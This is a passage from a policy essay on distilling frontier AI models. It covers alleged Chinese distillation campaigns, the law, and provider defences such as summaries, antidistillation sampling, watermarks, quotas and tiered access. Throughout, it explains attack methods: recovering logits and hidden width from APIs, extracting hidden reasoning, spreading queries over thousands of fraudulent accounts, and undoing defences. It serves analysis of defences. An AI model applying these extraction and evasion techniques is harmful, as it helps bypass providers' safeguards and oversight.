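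The agencies then drew a much larger conclusion from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy rather than a supplement to it. But while the scale shows how much a company wanted the outputs, it doesn't show how much they improved its models. The agencies may have secret evidence on that point, but the advisory includes none.

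Some of the published details are also hard to reconcile. The advisory lists the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, long after R1. DeepSeek later updated both of its models, so the agencies may have combined several versions, but the printed dates are inconsistent. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI gives away.

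The agencies and Lambert disagree about Kimi K3. According to the advisory, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train the model. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert thinks Fable 5 likely had no impact on K3 as a teacher because of the timing, though it could help later models. The agencies may have seen records that Lambert has not. Both could be partly right if Moonshot collected most of the data too late for it to affect K3.

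On 30 September, OpenAI publicly accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot for parts of the campaign but gave no hard evidence of the connection.

### Chinese replies and Chinese papers

The accused companies have said little in public, and the Chinese government has responded in their place. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked about the advisory, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

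China's commerce ministry first responded directly in July, after the accusations about K3. In a statement translated by CSET as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, it denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries. According to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026), the ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. After the September advisory, a foreign ministry spokesperson attributed China's progress to its own technological strength. According to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), published by the state-run Global Times, the commerce ministry called the allegations groundless, accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the United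 States acted against Chinese companies.

Chinese officials were more accommodating in private. According to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, US Commerce Department officials warned at meetings in Chengdu in July that collecting model outputs could in some cases amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against genuine theft, but made no concrete commitment.

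Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. These are better evidence than any accusation that the practice is common, because the researchers describe it themselves. In November 2024, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train an Alibaba model with 72 billion weights. Alibaba researchers reported in 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the practice is attractive because a team can pay for an expensive answer once and keep using it.

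The documented projects are ordinary engineering examples of the difference from fuel described earlier. They are fairly modest, and although they show that distillation is routine, they do not show that it produced China's best models. The Shanghai team warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs. Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but Reuters found that they do not instruct companies to distil American models.

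### How far behind Chinese models would be without it

By the summer of 2026 the gap between the best closed and open-weight models was fairly narrow. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that Kimi K3 generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on the tests Moonshot published, but trailed Claude Fable 5 and, on some tests, GPT-5.6 Sol. In September Anthropic warned that another Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, rivalled Claude Mythos in hacking ability, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

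The gap is wider in some subjects than these comparisons suggest. Lambert says American laboratories are far ahead on CritPt, a test of research-level physics. He also thinks the way Chinese developers approach benchmarks makes their models look somewhat closer to the leaders than they are.

Suppose a Chinese model reaches a given standard four months after the leading American model. If its developer would have needed five months without distillation, American outputs saved it one month. If it would have needed sixteen, they saved it a year. An outsider sees a four-month gap in both cases, so a narrow gap can't establish how much distillation contributed.

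Other explanations fit a narrow gap equally well. Epoch AI identifies three main ways for a laboratory with less computing power to keep up: improving its algorithms and data faster than its rivals, reproducing their innovations, or training on their models' outputs. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the laboratory that is behind more than the one in front. Training on a rival's outputs does this unusually well, because the leader has no stronger rival to learn from. For the same reason, the method can only help a laboratory catch up, which is roughly what US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent meant when he said in September that China distils American models and "can never get ahead of us".

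More conventional theft may also help Chinese developers keep up with American ones. In her Senate testimony, Toner described an intruder who got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google employee over stolen secrets, many of them about AI chips. In April hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. Such information can help a company build a model in ways that query access does not. Toner found strong evidence of Chinese distillation but thought it unlikely to be the only or even the primary reason Chinese developers follow so closely. She added that public information does not show how large a role distillation plays.

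A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap between US and Chinese models has narrowed. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and both sides have reasons to prefer their own account.

The answer also depends on what the developers would have done without distillation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* argues that they could hire Chinese experts to write the same kind of training data, and that they use models mainly because models are much cheaper. Strong open-weight models are another source of examples. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent laboratories most, since large technology companies have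 their own data, such as ByteDance's videos.

Lambert thinks the outputs of American models are useful to Chinese developers but not crucial to what Chinese models can do. He thinks they matter less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance. He also doubts that anyone could easily express the benefit as a number of months. Lambert is not a neutral observer, because he builds open models and has used other models' outputs to do it, but he has more practical experience with distillation than most people in the dispute.

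Chinese models sometimes introduce themselves as Claude, which Lambert attributes to training on Claude's answers. This is reasonable evidence that some of Claude's text went into them, but a model can pick up the name without acquiring much of Claude's ability. Comparing performance across subjects doesn't show whether distillation was the main cause either. If it were, Chinese models should be closest to the leaders in coding and agentic work, which Anthropic says the companies targeted. But every developer invests heavily in those subjects, so the companies' own work would produce the same pattern.

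The claim that distillation is the core of Chinese progress therefore goes well beyond the published evidence. More likely, outputs saved several companies time and money, perhaps a great deal in some subjects, while most of what makes their models good came from elsewhere. MiniMax is the most likely exception, because it collected so many outputs and was training a new model at the time.

### What the law says

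Distillation is not itself illegal, as Reuters noted in November 2026. The restrictions come mainly from contracts. OpenAI's terms limit the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid customers to train competing systems without permission. Winston & Strawn's *Is AI distillation by DeepSeek IP theft* (2025) also quotes a ban in OpenAI's terms on extracting outputs automatically. The American companies were therefore alleging breaches of contract in February 2026, although Google also called distillation a form of intellectual property theft.

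A contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it. A developer that trains on answers someone else collected may not have breached any contract, so contracts are a weak protection for answers that are so easy to copy. Trade-secret law might apply more broadly. Toner suggests that a developer that used distillation to recreate a competitor's training data may have acquired a trade secret by improper means.

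A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global (*AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds*, 2026) that American companies had chosen to lobby rather than sue because neither country's law defines distillation clearly enough. Their lobbying has had some effect, including the bill that a House committee passed in April. In a May post summarised in bayesiansapien's *The Distillation Panic* (2026), Lambert objected that the phrase "distillation attacks" confuses a standard technique with abuses such as using false identities. He warned that this confusion was also driving measures aimed at American companies that build on Chinese models.

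The US government announced on 16 November that it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips. Reuters suggested that distillation could make such restrictions less effective, but did not describe the new restrictions as a penalty for distillation.

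## The case for a restricted query service

The companies that accuse Chinese developers of distillation had been selling long, detailed answers to customers they barely knew. A provider can instead hide part of each answer, change the wording, add an invisible mark, and control who may ask and how often. Supporters of a restricted service think these measures can keep a model useful while making it slow and expensive to copy.

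### Lending the tool without the design

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) sets out the principle behind such a service. A file of model weights is both information, which people can inspect and copy, and a tool, which does useful work when a computer runs it. A developer that publishes the file gives away both, but one that keeps it on its own servers can let people use the tool, within limits, without letting them inspect or copy the weights.

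A restricted query service needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. For example, a developer can turn away customers who plan to use its model to diagnose illnesses, without having to remove medicine from the training data. Modification and reproduction controls stop customers from altering the model or building their own version without the use controls. Customers can get around the reproduction controls through distillation.

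Shevlane thought letting people query a system was safer than publishing part of it. For example, the developers of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot, worried about offensive replies, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was useless without that code, but users who found a substitute online had the complete system. Shevlane concluded that developers can't share just enough technical know-how to allow only the good uses. Nobody can take back published information, and anyone can pass it on, whereas a provider can close a service or require a login.

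Structured access protects the weights well. But an archive of answers has the same two drawbacks as published information, so how well structured access protects the capability depends on how much each answer reveals.

### What logits reveal

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed how a customer could work out part of a model from the probabilities that some providers used to return alongside the text. Just before it picks a token, a language model has a list of h numbers, its hidden state. It multiplies this list by a fixed matrix W to get one logit for each token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary runs to tens of thousands of tokens, but h, the model's hidden width, is usually a few thousand, so the logits can vary in only h independent ways.

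Suppose a tiny model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden width of 2. A hidden state of (a, b) gives the logits a, b, a + b and 2a − b. The table shows the logits for four prompts with hidden states (1, 2), (3, 1), (5, 5) and (2, −1). A customer sees the logits but not the hidden states.

| Token | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 5 | −1 |
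| C | 3 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The column for prompt 3 is the second column plus twice the first, and the column for prompt 4 is the second minus the first. Any further prompt would also give a mixture of the first two columns. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of columns that can produce all the others in this way. Here it is 2, the same as the hidden width. The customer also nearly learns W, because the first two columns together equal W multiplied by an unknown 2 × 2 matrix.

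Carlini and colleagues needed slightly more than 2,048 sets of logits to find the width of an open-weight model that was 2,048 dimensions wide. Rounding errors blur the exact rank of the matrix of logits, so they looked for the point after which new columns added almost nothing. Their result was correct or off by one for five of the six open-weight models they tried. For GPT-2 Small they got 757 instead of the official 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

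Commercial services did not return complete logits. But OpenAI's service returned probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose, and customers could combine these features to recover the remaining logits. With OpenAI's permission, the researchers found the width of its ada model, 1,024, for about $1 and recovered the final layer for $4. Finding the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo cost about $200 and $800. The researchers estimated that extracting the final layers would cost $2,000 and $8,000 but did not do so, and they kept the widths secret at OpenAI's request.

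All this exposes very little of a model. In a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights, the final layer has 32,000 × 8,192 entries, or about 262 million, 0.4 percent of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers behind it and no immediate practical use for the one they had. The width gives a rough idea of a model's total size, which developers like to keep secret, but a competitor would probably gain more from a few thousand good answers from the model.

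OpenAI and Google changed their services after the researchers warned them, either to block the method or to make it more expensive. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues report in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) that many providers now restrict token probabilities. This has the more important effect of also blocking the usual form of on-policy distillation. The changes hurt developers who used the restricted features for ordinary purposes, such as adjusting token scores to keep a model's answers within a fixed format. Customers still receive text, which was all that DeepSeek's student models trained on.

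### Summaries in place of reasoning

A model trained on another model's outputs learns much more from worked solutions than from bare answers. For this reason, the main American laboratories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, now return only a summary of their models' reasoning with the complete final answer. Anthropic went further with Claude Fable 5, the version of its strongest model released to the public in June 2026. When Claude Fable 5 uses software tools on a task, it comments on its work between steps, and a smaller model now paraphrases most of those comments before the customer sees them.

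There is some evidence that defences on a query service can reduce how much capability its outputs leak. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's own document, Anthropic tested this by training base models on transcripts from its service. Models trained on transcripts produced with the defences on gained clearly less in coding and cyber-attack tasks. The results in biology were mixed, and Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to evade them.

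Javaheri and colleagues got a much less encouraging result by letting the copier continue training. They had a weak model reconstruct rough reasoning from the summaries and final answers, then trained a student with 3 billion weights on it. At first this student did worse than one trained on the full traces, but after both went through reinforcement learning, the difference on hard mathematics problems nearly disappeared. This happened whether the teacher was an open-weight model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5 mini. Rough traces seem to be enough because they only have to help the student solve a hard problem occasionally, and reinforcement learning then makes those successes frequent.

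The two findings are compatible because Anthropic tested its students straight after distillation, before the stage at which Javaheri and colleagues saw the protection fade. But their students were small and their problems were all mathematical, so summaries may still give more protection on long coding tasks. *TraceForge* (2026) supports this possibility. It describes an earlier method of reconstructing hidden reasoning that worked better than training on answers alone, and sometimes better than training on the original traces, but did less well in coding because the style and format didn't match. Researchers are still improving these methods. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) describes one that learns from several other models how reasoning relates to the final response, to compensate for the trace the provider hides.

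Honest users lose the chance to check the model's working. A provider could protect itself better by cutting more, but as Javaheri and colleagues point out, a mathematician who asks for a proof needs every step just as much as a copier does. (Summaries do have one benefit for everybody, which is that they keep the model from repeating passwords it has memorised.)

A service that hides its model's reasoning also has to stop people from extracting it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that several companies found ways to make Claude reveal its reasoning. In response, Anthropic stopped new accounts on its API (the interface customers' software uses to query a model) from editing the parts of a conversation that come before the reasoning. The restriction also affects developers who edit conversations for legitimate reasons.

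### Outputs that teach badly

A more ambitious idea is to keep the reasoning visible but make it bad training data. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed the best-known method. Whenever the teacher picks a token, it favours tokens that would harm a student trained on them. The probability of choosing token y becomes proportional to

exp( ln p(y) / τ + λΔ(y) )

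where p(y) is the teacher's normal probability and τ is the temperature. Δ(y) estimates how much damage the token would do, and λ sets how much weight the provider gives to damage.

The provider doesn't know what student a copier will train, so it estimates the damage on a small model of its own, the proxy. It first calculates g, the direction in which a change to the proxy's weights w would increase its errors on a chosen task fastest. Then it compares the proxy with a copy whose weights have moved a tiny distance ε in that direction:

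Δ(y) = [ ln p(y; w + εg) − ln p(y; w) ] / ε

If making the proxy worse also makes a token more likely, training a model to produce that token should make the model worse. This is because, for very small changes, both effects depend on the same product of two gradients. The calculation requires running the proxy and its altered copy once each for every token, which takes little compute if the proxy is small.

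The earlier example about the capital of Tanzania shows how the method can make the teacher less accurate. At a temperature of 1, the teacher answered "Dodoma" 88 percent of the time. Suppose that Δ is −1 for Dodoma and +1 for both wrong answers. The teacher then gives the right answer 73 percent of the time with λ at 0.5, and slightly less than half the time with λ at 1. A one-word answer is an especially bad case because any change makes it wrong. Long reasoning offers many choices between equally good wordings, and the method is meant to do its damage through those choices.

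Savani and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling on school mathematics problems, using a teacher model with 7 billion weights and a student with 3 billion. They compared it with raising the temperature, which also makes a teacher's text worse to learn from. When the temperature was high enough to push the student below its accuracy before distillation, the teacher got only 20 percent of the problems right, compared with 70 percent under antidistillation sampling. Libon and colleagues estimate that the method lowers the student's accuracy by about 40 percent and the teacher's by about 20 percent.

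An honest customer would notice the difference. In one published example, from a setting at which the teacher was correct about 71 percent of the time, a customer asks how much a painter earned this month. The reply opens with fragments such as "drinks fiber" and an apology for being unable to help with painting charges before reaching the correct answer of $1,200.

The defence was also fairly easy to undo. Libon and colleagues noticed that the altered traces often contain repetitions. Deleting them brought the student back above its starting accuracy at every setting where the teacher kept at least 70 percent. With twice as many queries as problems, the student recovered almost completely at the three mildest settings. A provider can't easily forbid those extra queries, because the defence makes the teacher wrong more often. Honest customers therefore have to ask again, and a copier can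 do so just as often without standing out.

Javaheri and colleagues found that further training removes much of the remaining harm to students. They altered a teacher's outputs in three versions, which cut the teacher's performance by 10, 30 and 86 percent. After reinforcement learning, students of the 10 and 30 percent versions did almost as well as a student of the unaltered teacher. The 86 percent version did lasting harm, but only because the teacher had become very bad. They think even a 10 percent loss would probably be too much for a commercial service.

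Newer methods try to damage the text less. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) rewrites traces to keep their information but teach a student model less. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) changes only the few parts of a trace that matter most, which also makes the changes harder to spot. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that its rewritten traces cut a student's accuracy on a broad knowledge test to about 10 percent, close to random guessing. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that a defence should have to pass a test of whether its traces are fluent and useful, as well as a test of whether the teacher still gets the answers right.

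These results may not last any better than the original one. According to Libon and colleagues, the tests of the first three methods assumed a copier who asks each question once, trains on the uncleaned answers and stops there. A company serious enough to worry a provider would probably clean the data, ask again and continue with reinforcement learning.

Altering answers in secret also makes customers stop trusting the service. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 originally described a safeguard, hidden from users, against requests to help develop frontier AI. Researchers protested, and two days after the release the company announced that such requests would visibly go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8 (WinBuzzer, 2026). WinBuzzer describes the hidden safeguard as aimed at distillation, but the system card ties it to AI development, and *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*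 points out that users did get a notice when Fable classified a request as distillation. A benefit-sharing scheme would be unlikely to survive if its members discovered they were getting deliberately bad answers.

### Watermarks that survive training

A provider that can't stop copying may still want to prove that it happened. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to mark text without readers noticing. Before each word, the software picks a random set of "green" tokens and makes the model slightly more likely to use them. The effect on quality is negligible, and anyone who knows how the software picks the sets can detect the mark by counting the green tokens.

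Suppose half of all tokens are green at each step. An ordinary text of 1,000 tokens will contain about 500 green ones, with a standard deviation of 16. A marked text might contain 600, which is more than six standard deviations above average and would practically never happen by chance.

A student model trained on marked text picks up a faint version of the same preference. If it chose green tokens 51 percent of the time, nobody could tell from 1,000 tokens. But 100,000 tokens would contain about 51,000 green ones instead of 50,000, with a standard deviation of only 158, so the evidence would be as strong as before. The provider therefore needs a lot of text from the suspected copy.

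*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) showed that watermarked text leaves traces in student models trained on it. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a thesis with a chapter based on that work, reports that the test could detect these traces with a p-value below 10⁻⁵ even when only 5 percent of the training text was watermarked. A student that had never seen watermarked text would produce so strong a signal less than once in 100,000 tries. Without a watermark, detection was difficult in the most realistic cases.

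Watermarks are the least burdensome of these measures because they barely affect honest users. Much like the isotopes that laboratories use to trace where uranium has been, they reveal a leak only after the material has moved. They are also easier to remove than isotopes. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that models trained on watermarked text can learn to produce it, but stop doing so after further training on normal text. It also warned that someone could imitate a company's watermark to make damaging text look like the company's own.

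Proof that marked text was in the training data also does not quite prove copying, because the public web contains a lot of AI-written text and a developer can say, as DeepSeek did, that it collected some by accident. A provider can also test only the models it can query, so a watermark would be unlikely to expose a government that copied a model and kept the copy inside its own ministries.

### Identity checks and quotas

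The remaining measures apply to customers, not outputs. Anthropic doesn't serve China, Russia or Iran. It can demand proof of identity from accounts that appear to be operating from those countries or reselling access, and it bans those that fail the check. It also uses classifiers, programs that sort requests by type, to detect extraction attempts.

Quotas on each customer's queries seem to be the most direct way to limit how much output a customer collects, but they work only as well as the provider can tell when many accounts belong to one customer. Anthropic counts an attempt at distillation as successful only if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and yields a real improvement on tests of risky abilities. With a quota of 100 queries a day, one account would need 100 days to collect that many transcripts, but a customer with 100 accounts could do it in one day.

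Anthropic's figures show that a large campaign can spread its requests thinly over many accounts. It says Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, or around 850 each. That is heavy use, though perhaps not impossible for a programmer who leaves an agent running. Anthropic also says Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days and used a network of 5,380 accounts. If Moonshot spread the requests evenly, each account sent fewer than six a day, too few for any quota that an honest customer would accept to catch.

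A quota limits what each customer can ask, but a developer can avoid it altogether by collecting answers given to other people. According to Anthropic, some resellers that offer Claude to people in unsupported countries save the conversations and sell them to AI developers. The queries then come from real users with real questions, and the developer that trains on the answers sends none. People also publish model outputs for ordinary reasons, as they did with the conversations used to train early imitations of ChatGPT, and collections of reasoning traces are available to download.

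Providers can respond by looking for patterns across many queries and accounts. Javaheri and colleagues think this is the most promising direction, because a single request for a proof looks the same whoever sends it, while thousands of related requests may not. They note that existing systems of this kind seem to detect campaigns only afterwards. Such systems also require the provider to keep records. According to the commentary on the risk report, Anthropic is moving towards storing conversations with its most capable models for 30 days, which affects customers who had an agreement that it would store nothing. Hospitals and banks, for example, may have good reasons to want such an agreement.

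Identity checks make quotas more effective by making each account harder to get, though they don't make copying impossible. A copier who needs 1,000 accounts will have much more trouble if each one requires a passport instead of a disposable email address.

### Tiers and blocked subjects

A provider can also give different customers different levels of access to the same model. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had identical weights. Anyone could use Fable 5, but classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation or frontier AI development, and redirected them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and was available only to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic kept this arrangement for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, when it let organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research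 apply for access to Mythos.

The tiers have worked well so far. By September Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview. Anthropic also describes how Z.ai tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, gave up because of the safeguards, and moved on to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which its staff thought had weaker safeguards. This is the best evidence that a restriction has stopped a determined copier. It also shows that a provider's protection depends partly on its competitors' safeguards, since Z.ai still found other models to copy.

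Vetting users does not help if access keys leak. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. No weights leaked, but two weeks is long enough to collect many model outputs.

Most users seem to lose little from the restrictions. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early estimate that more than 95 percent of Fable sessions never fall back to the older model. It adds that the cybersecurity and biology filters appear quite sensitive, and they often affect the people with most to gain from the model, such as biologists. A country outside the trusted group can lose much more, as happened when an American order shut the European agencies out of Mythos 5.

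A provider that blocks a field should expect to slow copying there, perhaps by a lot, but not to prevent it, because training on harmless-looking outputs can still raise a student model's ability in that field. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) reports that training an open-weight model on answers that safeguards had allowed closed about 40 percent of the gap between it and an unrestricted frontier model in a restricted field.

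### A ministry as the customer

Most of these measures come from an open market, where the provider's hardest problem is not knowing who its customers are. The ministry in a benefit-sharing agreement is easier to deal with because the provider knows who it is serving, can count everything it sends the ministry and can write a penalty for copying into the agreement. A single international provider would also avoid the commercial pressure that Javaheri and colleagues describe, in which customers prefer a better model with weaker defences to a safer one that is harder to use.

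The volume of answers would still be a problem. If a ministry has 400 staff and each asks 10 questions a day for 250 working days, it receives a million answers in a year, more than DeepSeek used to train its student models. The ministry's answers would be less useful for training, since they would lack full reasoning and cover only what the staff needed. A quota low enough to rule out copying would prevent the ministry from doing most of the work it wanted the model for.

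The provider would therefore have to monitor the ministry's queries. Someone assembling a training set tends to send problems from dozens of subjects, or thousands of variations on one, while officials drafting regulations do neither. This monitoring could work quite well with a known customer. But a foreign company or an international body would be reading a government's questions, including those about its budget, its negotiations and its army, so some governments would rather go without the service.

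Even with monitoring, an archive of honest use is also good training data for the work the ministry does most. The restrictions protect abilities the ministry rarely uses, such as designing chips or training frontier models, much better than the ones it uses every day. Even the rarely used abilities would not be fully protected, because training a student model in one subject can improve it in others. Still, that leak would be acceptable in many benefit-sharing schemes, because their designers aren't worried about a copied assistant that is good at drafting regulations.

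## The case for sharing finished results instead of access

Even a restricted and closely watched service gives the ministry a model it can use for many kinds of work. The provider could instead keep the model to itself and share finished results, such as a medicine, a proof, a new material or a forecast, after people have chosen and checked them. This is closer to delivering reactor fuel than any form of access is, because the recipient benefits without ever querying the model.

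### Hiring a model to build models

The argument's main premise is that a query service can help a customer build AI even if nobody trains a model on the answers. The customer can put the model to work on AI research, as it would an engineer.

AI companies already use their models to speed up AI development. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. The company also asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about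 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Engineers have usually put far more effort into the code for a large training run, which leaves less room for improvement, but even doubling its speed would help a country short of processors.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) came close to testing the premise directly, because they forbade distillation. They had AI researchers running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Each AI researcher read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote the code, trained the small model for about half an hour on one processor and used the score to plan its next attempt. A monitor rejected any method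 whose training data came from the AI researcher or from any larger model. In about three-quarters of the methods, the small model learned at least partly from its own outputs. The improvement therefore came from Claude's work on the methods rather than from copies of Claude's answers.

The AI's best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems that experienced human researchers also tackled, and it took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Anthropic says that on deception, the AI researchers closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score, while the humans closed 20 percent. An AI researcher cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human. The comparison was uneven because the humans submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the AI's best method was chosen from roughly 150.

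Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, assemble training data for an early version of a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8, using simple templates and public datasets. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65 percent on an automated audit of its behaviour, against 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. The data was meant only to improve the stronger model's behaviour, not its capability, and the early version had already been through most of its expensive training. Still, a developer's own staff would normally do this work.

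People chose the problems and the tests in all of these cases. Anthropic reported that in an earlier project, AI agents closed 97 percent of a performance gap for about $18,000, after two human researchers had closed 23 percent in a week. But the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) put none of the three new models at the company's "High" level for AI self-improvement. So a query service could give a customer fast, cheap help with many of the steps in building a frontier model, but the customer would still need processors, data and people who know what to try.

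A provider can try to block this kind of help, but only imperfectly. Claude Opus 4.8, the model Chen and colleagues used as their researcher, at first handled the requests about AI development that Claude Fable 5 turned away. Speeding up a training program also looks much like speeding up any other program. Fuel suppliers don't have this problem, because a utility can't use a fuel assembly to design a centrifuge.

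### From a medicine to a general service

Several arrangements fall between a finished product and a general service. The table gives rough estimates of what one recipient might get in a year.

| What the provider shares | Outputs | Who chooses the inputs | What the recipient could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A physical product, such as a medicine | One, repeated in every dose | The provider | The molecule, if a laboratory analyses it |
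| Published designs | Tens to thousands | The provider, perhaps from requests | The designs, and some patterns in one field |
| A large dataset | Millions | The provider | Much of one narrow ability |
| A narrow service | About 11,000 per user | The recipient, within one field | The same ability, aimed where the recipient needs it |
| A general service | About a million | The recipient, on any subject | Many abilities, with AI labour as well |

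The estimate for a narrow service assumes 30 queries a day, and the one for a general service is based on the ministry with 400 staff described earlier.

Chemists can work out a great deal about a medicine's design from a sample, and AI is making this quicker. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5 took 23 minutes to turn a laboratory's raw data into a table of a molecule's hydrogen atoms. But the most a chemist can recover from a medicine is the molecule, which is a single output of the model that found it. The chemist can't tell from the molecule how the model found it or what the model would propose for another disease.

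A design carries very little information. If a model designs a protein of 80 amino acids, with 20 possibilities at each position, the design contains at most 80 × log₂ 20, or about 346 bits. A thousand such designs come to 43 kilobytes, roughly as much as 7,000 words of plain text. A forecast given as a whole-number percentage carries even less, under seven bits.

The amount of data released is a poor guide on its own, though, to how much a student model can learn from it, as s1 showed with only 1,000 worked solutions. Proofs are worked solutions too. Published proofs leave out the failed attempts that make reasoning traces so useful to a student model, but a thousand of them would probably still teach it more than a thousand protein designs, and far more than a thousand forecasts.

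A recipient that writes its own questions can also aim them at whatever its student model gets wrong, which it can't do with results that somebody else picked.

A service's name does not determine where it belongs in the table. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* describes a specialised model for life-science research, open to eligible organisations through a trusted-access programme. But the model includes GPT-5.5's ability to write code and use software tools. Unless OpenAI blocks other uses, a laboratory with access has something close to a general-purpose model.

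Sharing the physical product leaks the least capability and also requires the least of the recipient. A country with clinics can use a medicine even if it lacks the pharmaceutical industry needed to make one from a design. Sharing only physical products, the most restrictive arrangement, may therefore be the most useful one for the poorest countries.

### AlphaFold's answers as training data

Google DeepMind's family of AlphaFold models predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. The European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) publishes the predictions in a public database. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes* give the current total as 241,070,489 structures. The database follows UniProt, a catalogue of known protein sequences, so its managers add and remove predictions as the catalogue changes. Biologists can look up a protein's predicted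 structure there without running the model again.

Each AlphaFold prediction is a finished result, but a large collection of them can also be used as training data. *Evaluating representation learning on the protein structure universe* (2024) describes a package of 2.27 million representative structures, which researchers had selected by grouping 214 million AlphaFold predictions by shape. Engineers can load the package straight into their training software.

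Wang, Lu and colleagues at Apple used predictions on an even larger scale in *SimpleFold* (2025). They trained a structure-prediction model on roughly 9 million protein structures. Only about 160,000 came from experiments, and the rest were predictions by AlphaFold and a similar model, ESMFold. They compared shapes using the TM-score, which is 1 for a perfect match.

| Test | AlphaFold 2 | SimpleFold | SimpleFold's score as a share of AlphaFold 2's |
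|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEO22 (183 proteins) | 0.863 | 0.837 | 97% |
| CASP14 (70 harder proteins) | 0.845 | 0.720 | 85% |

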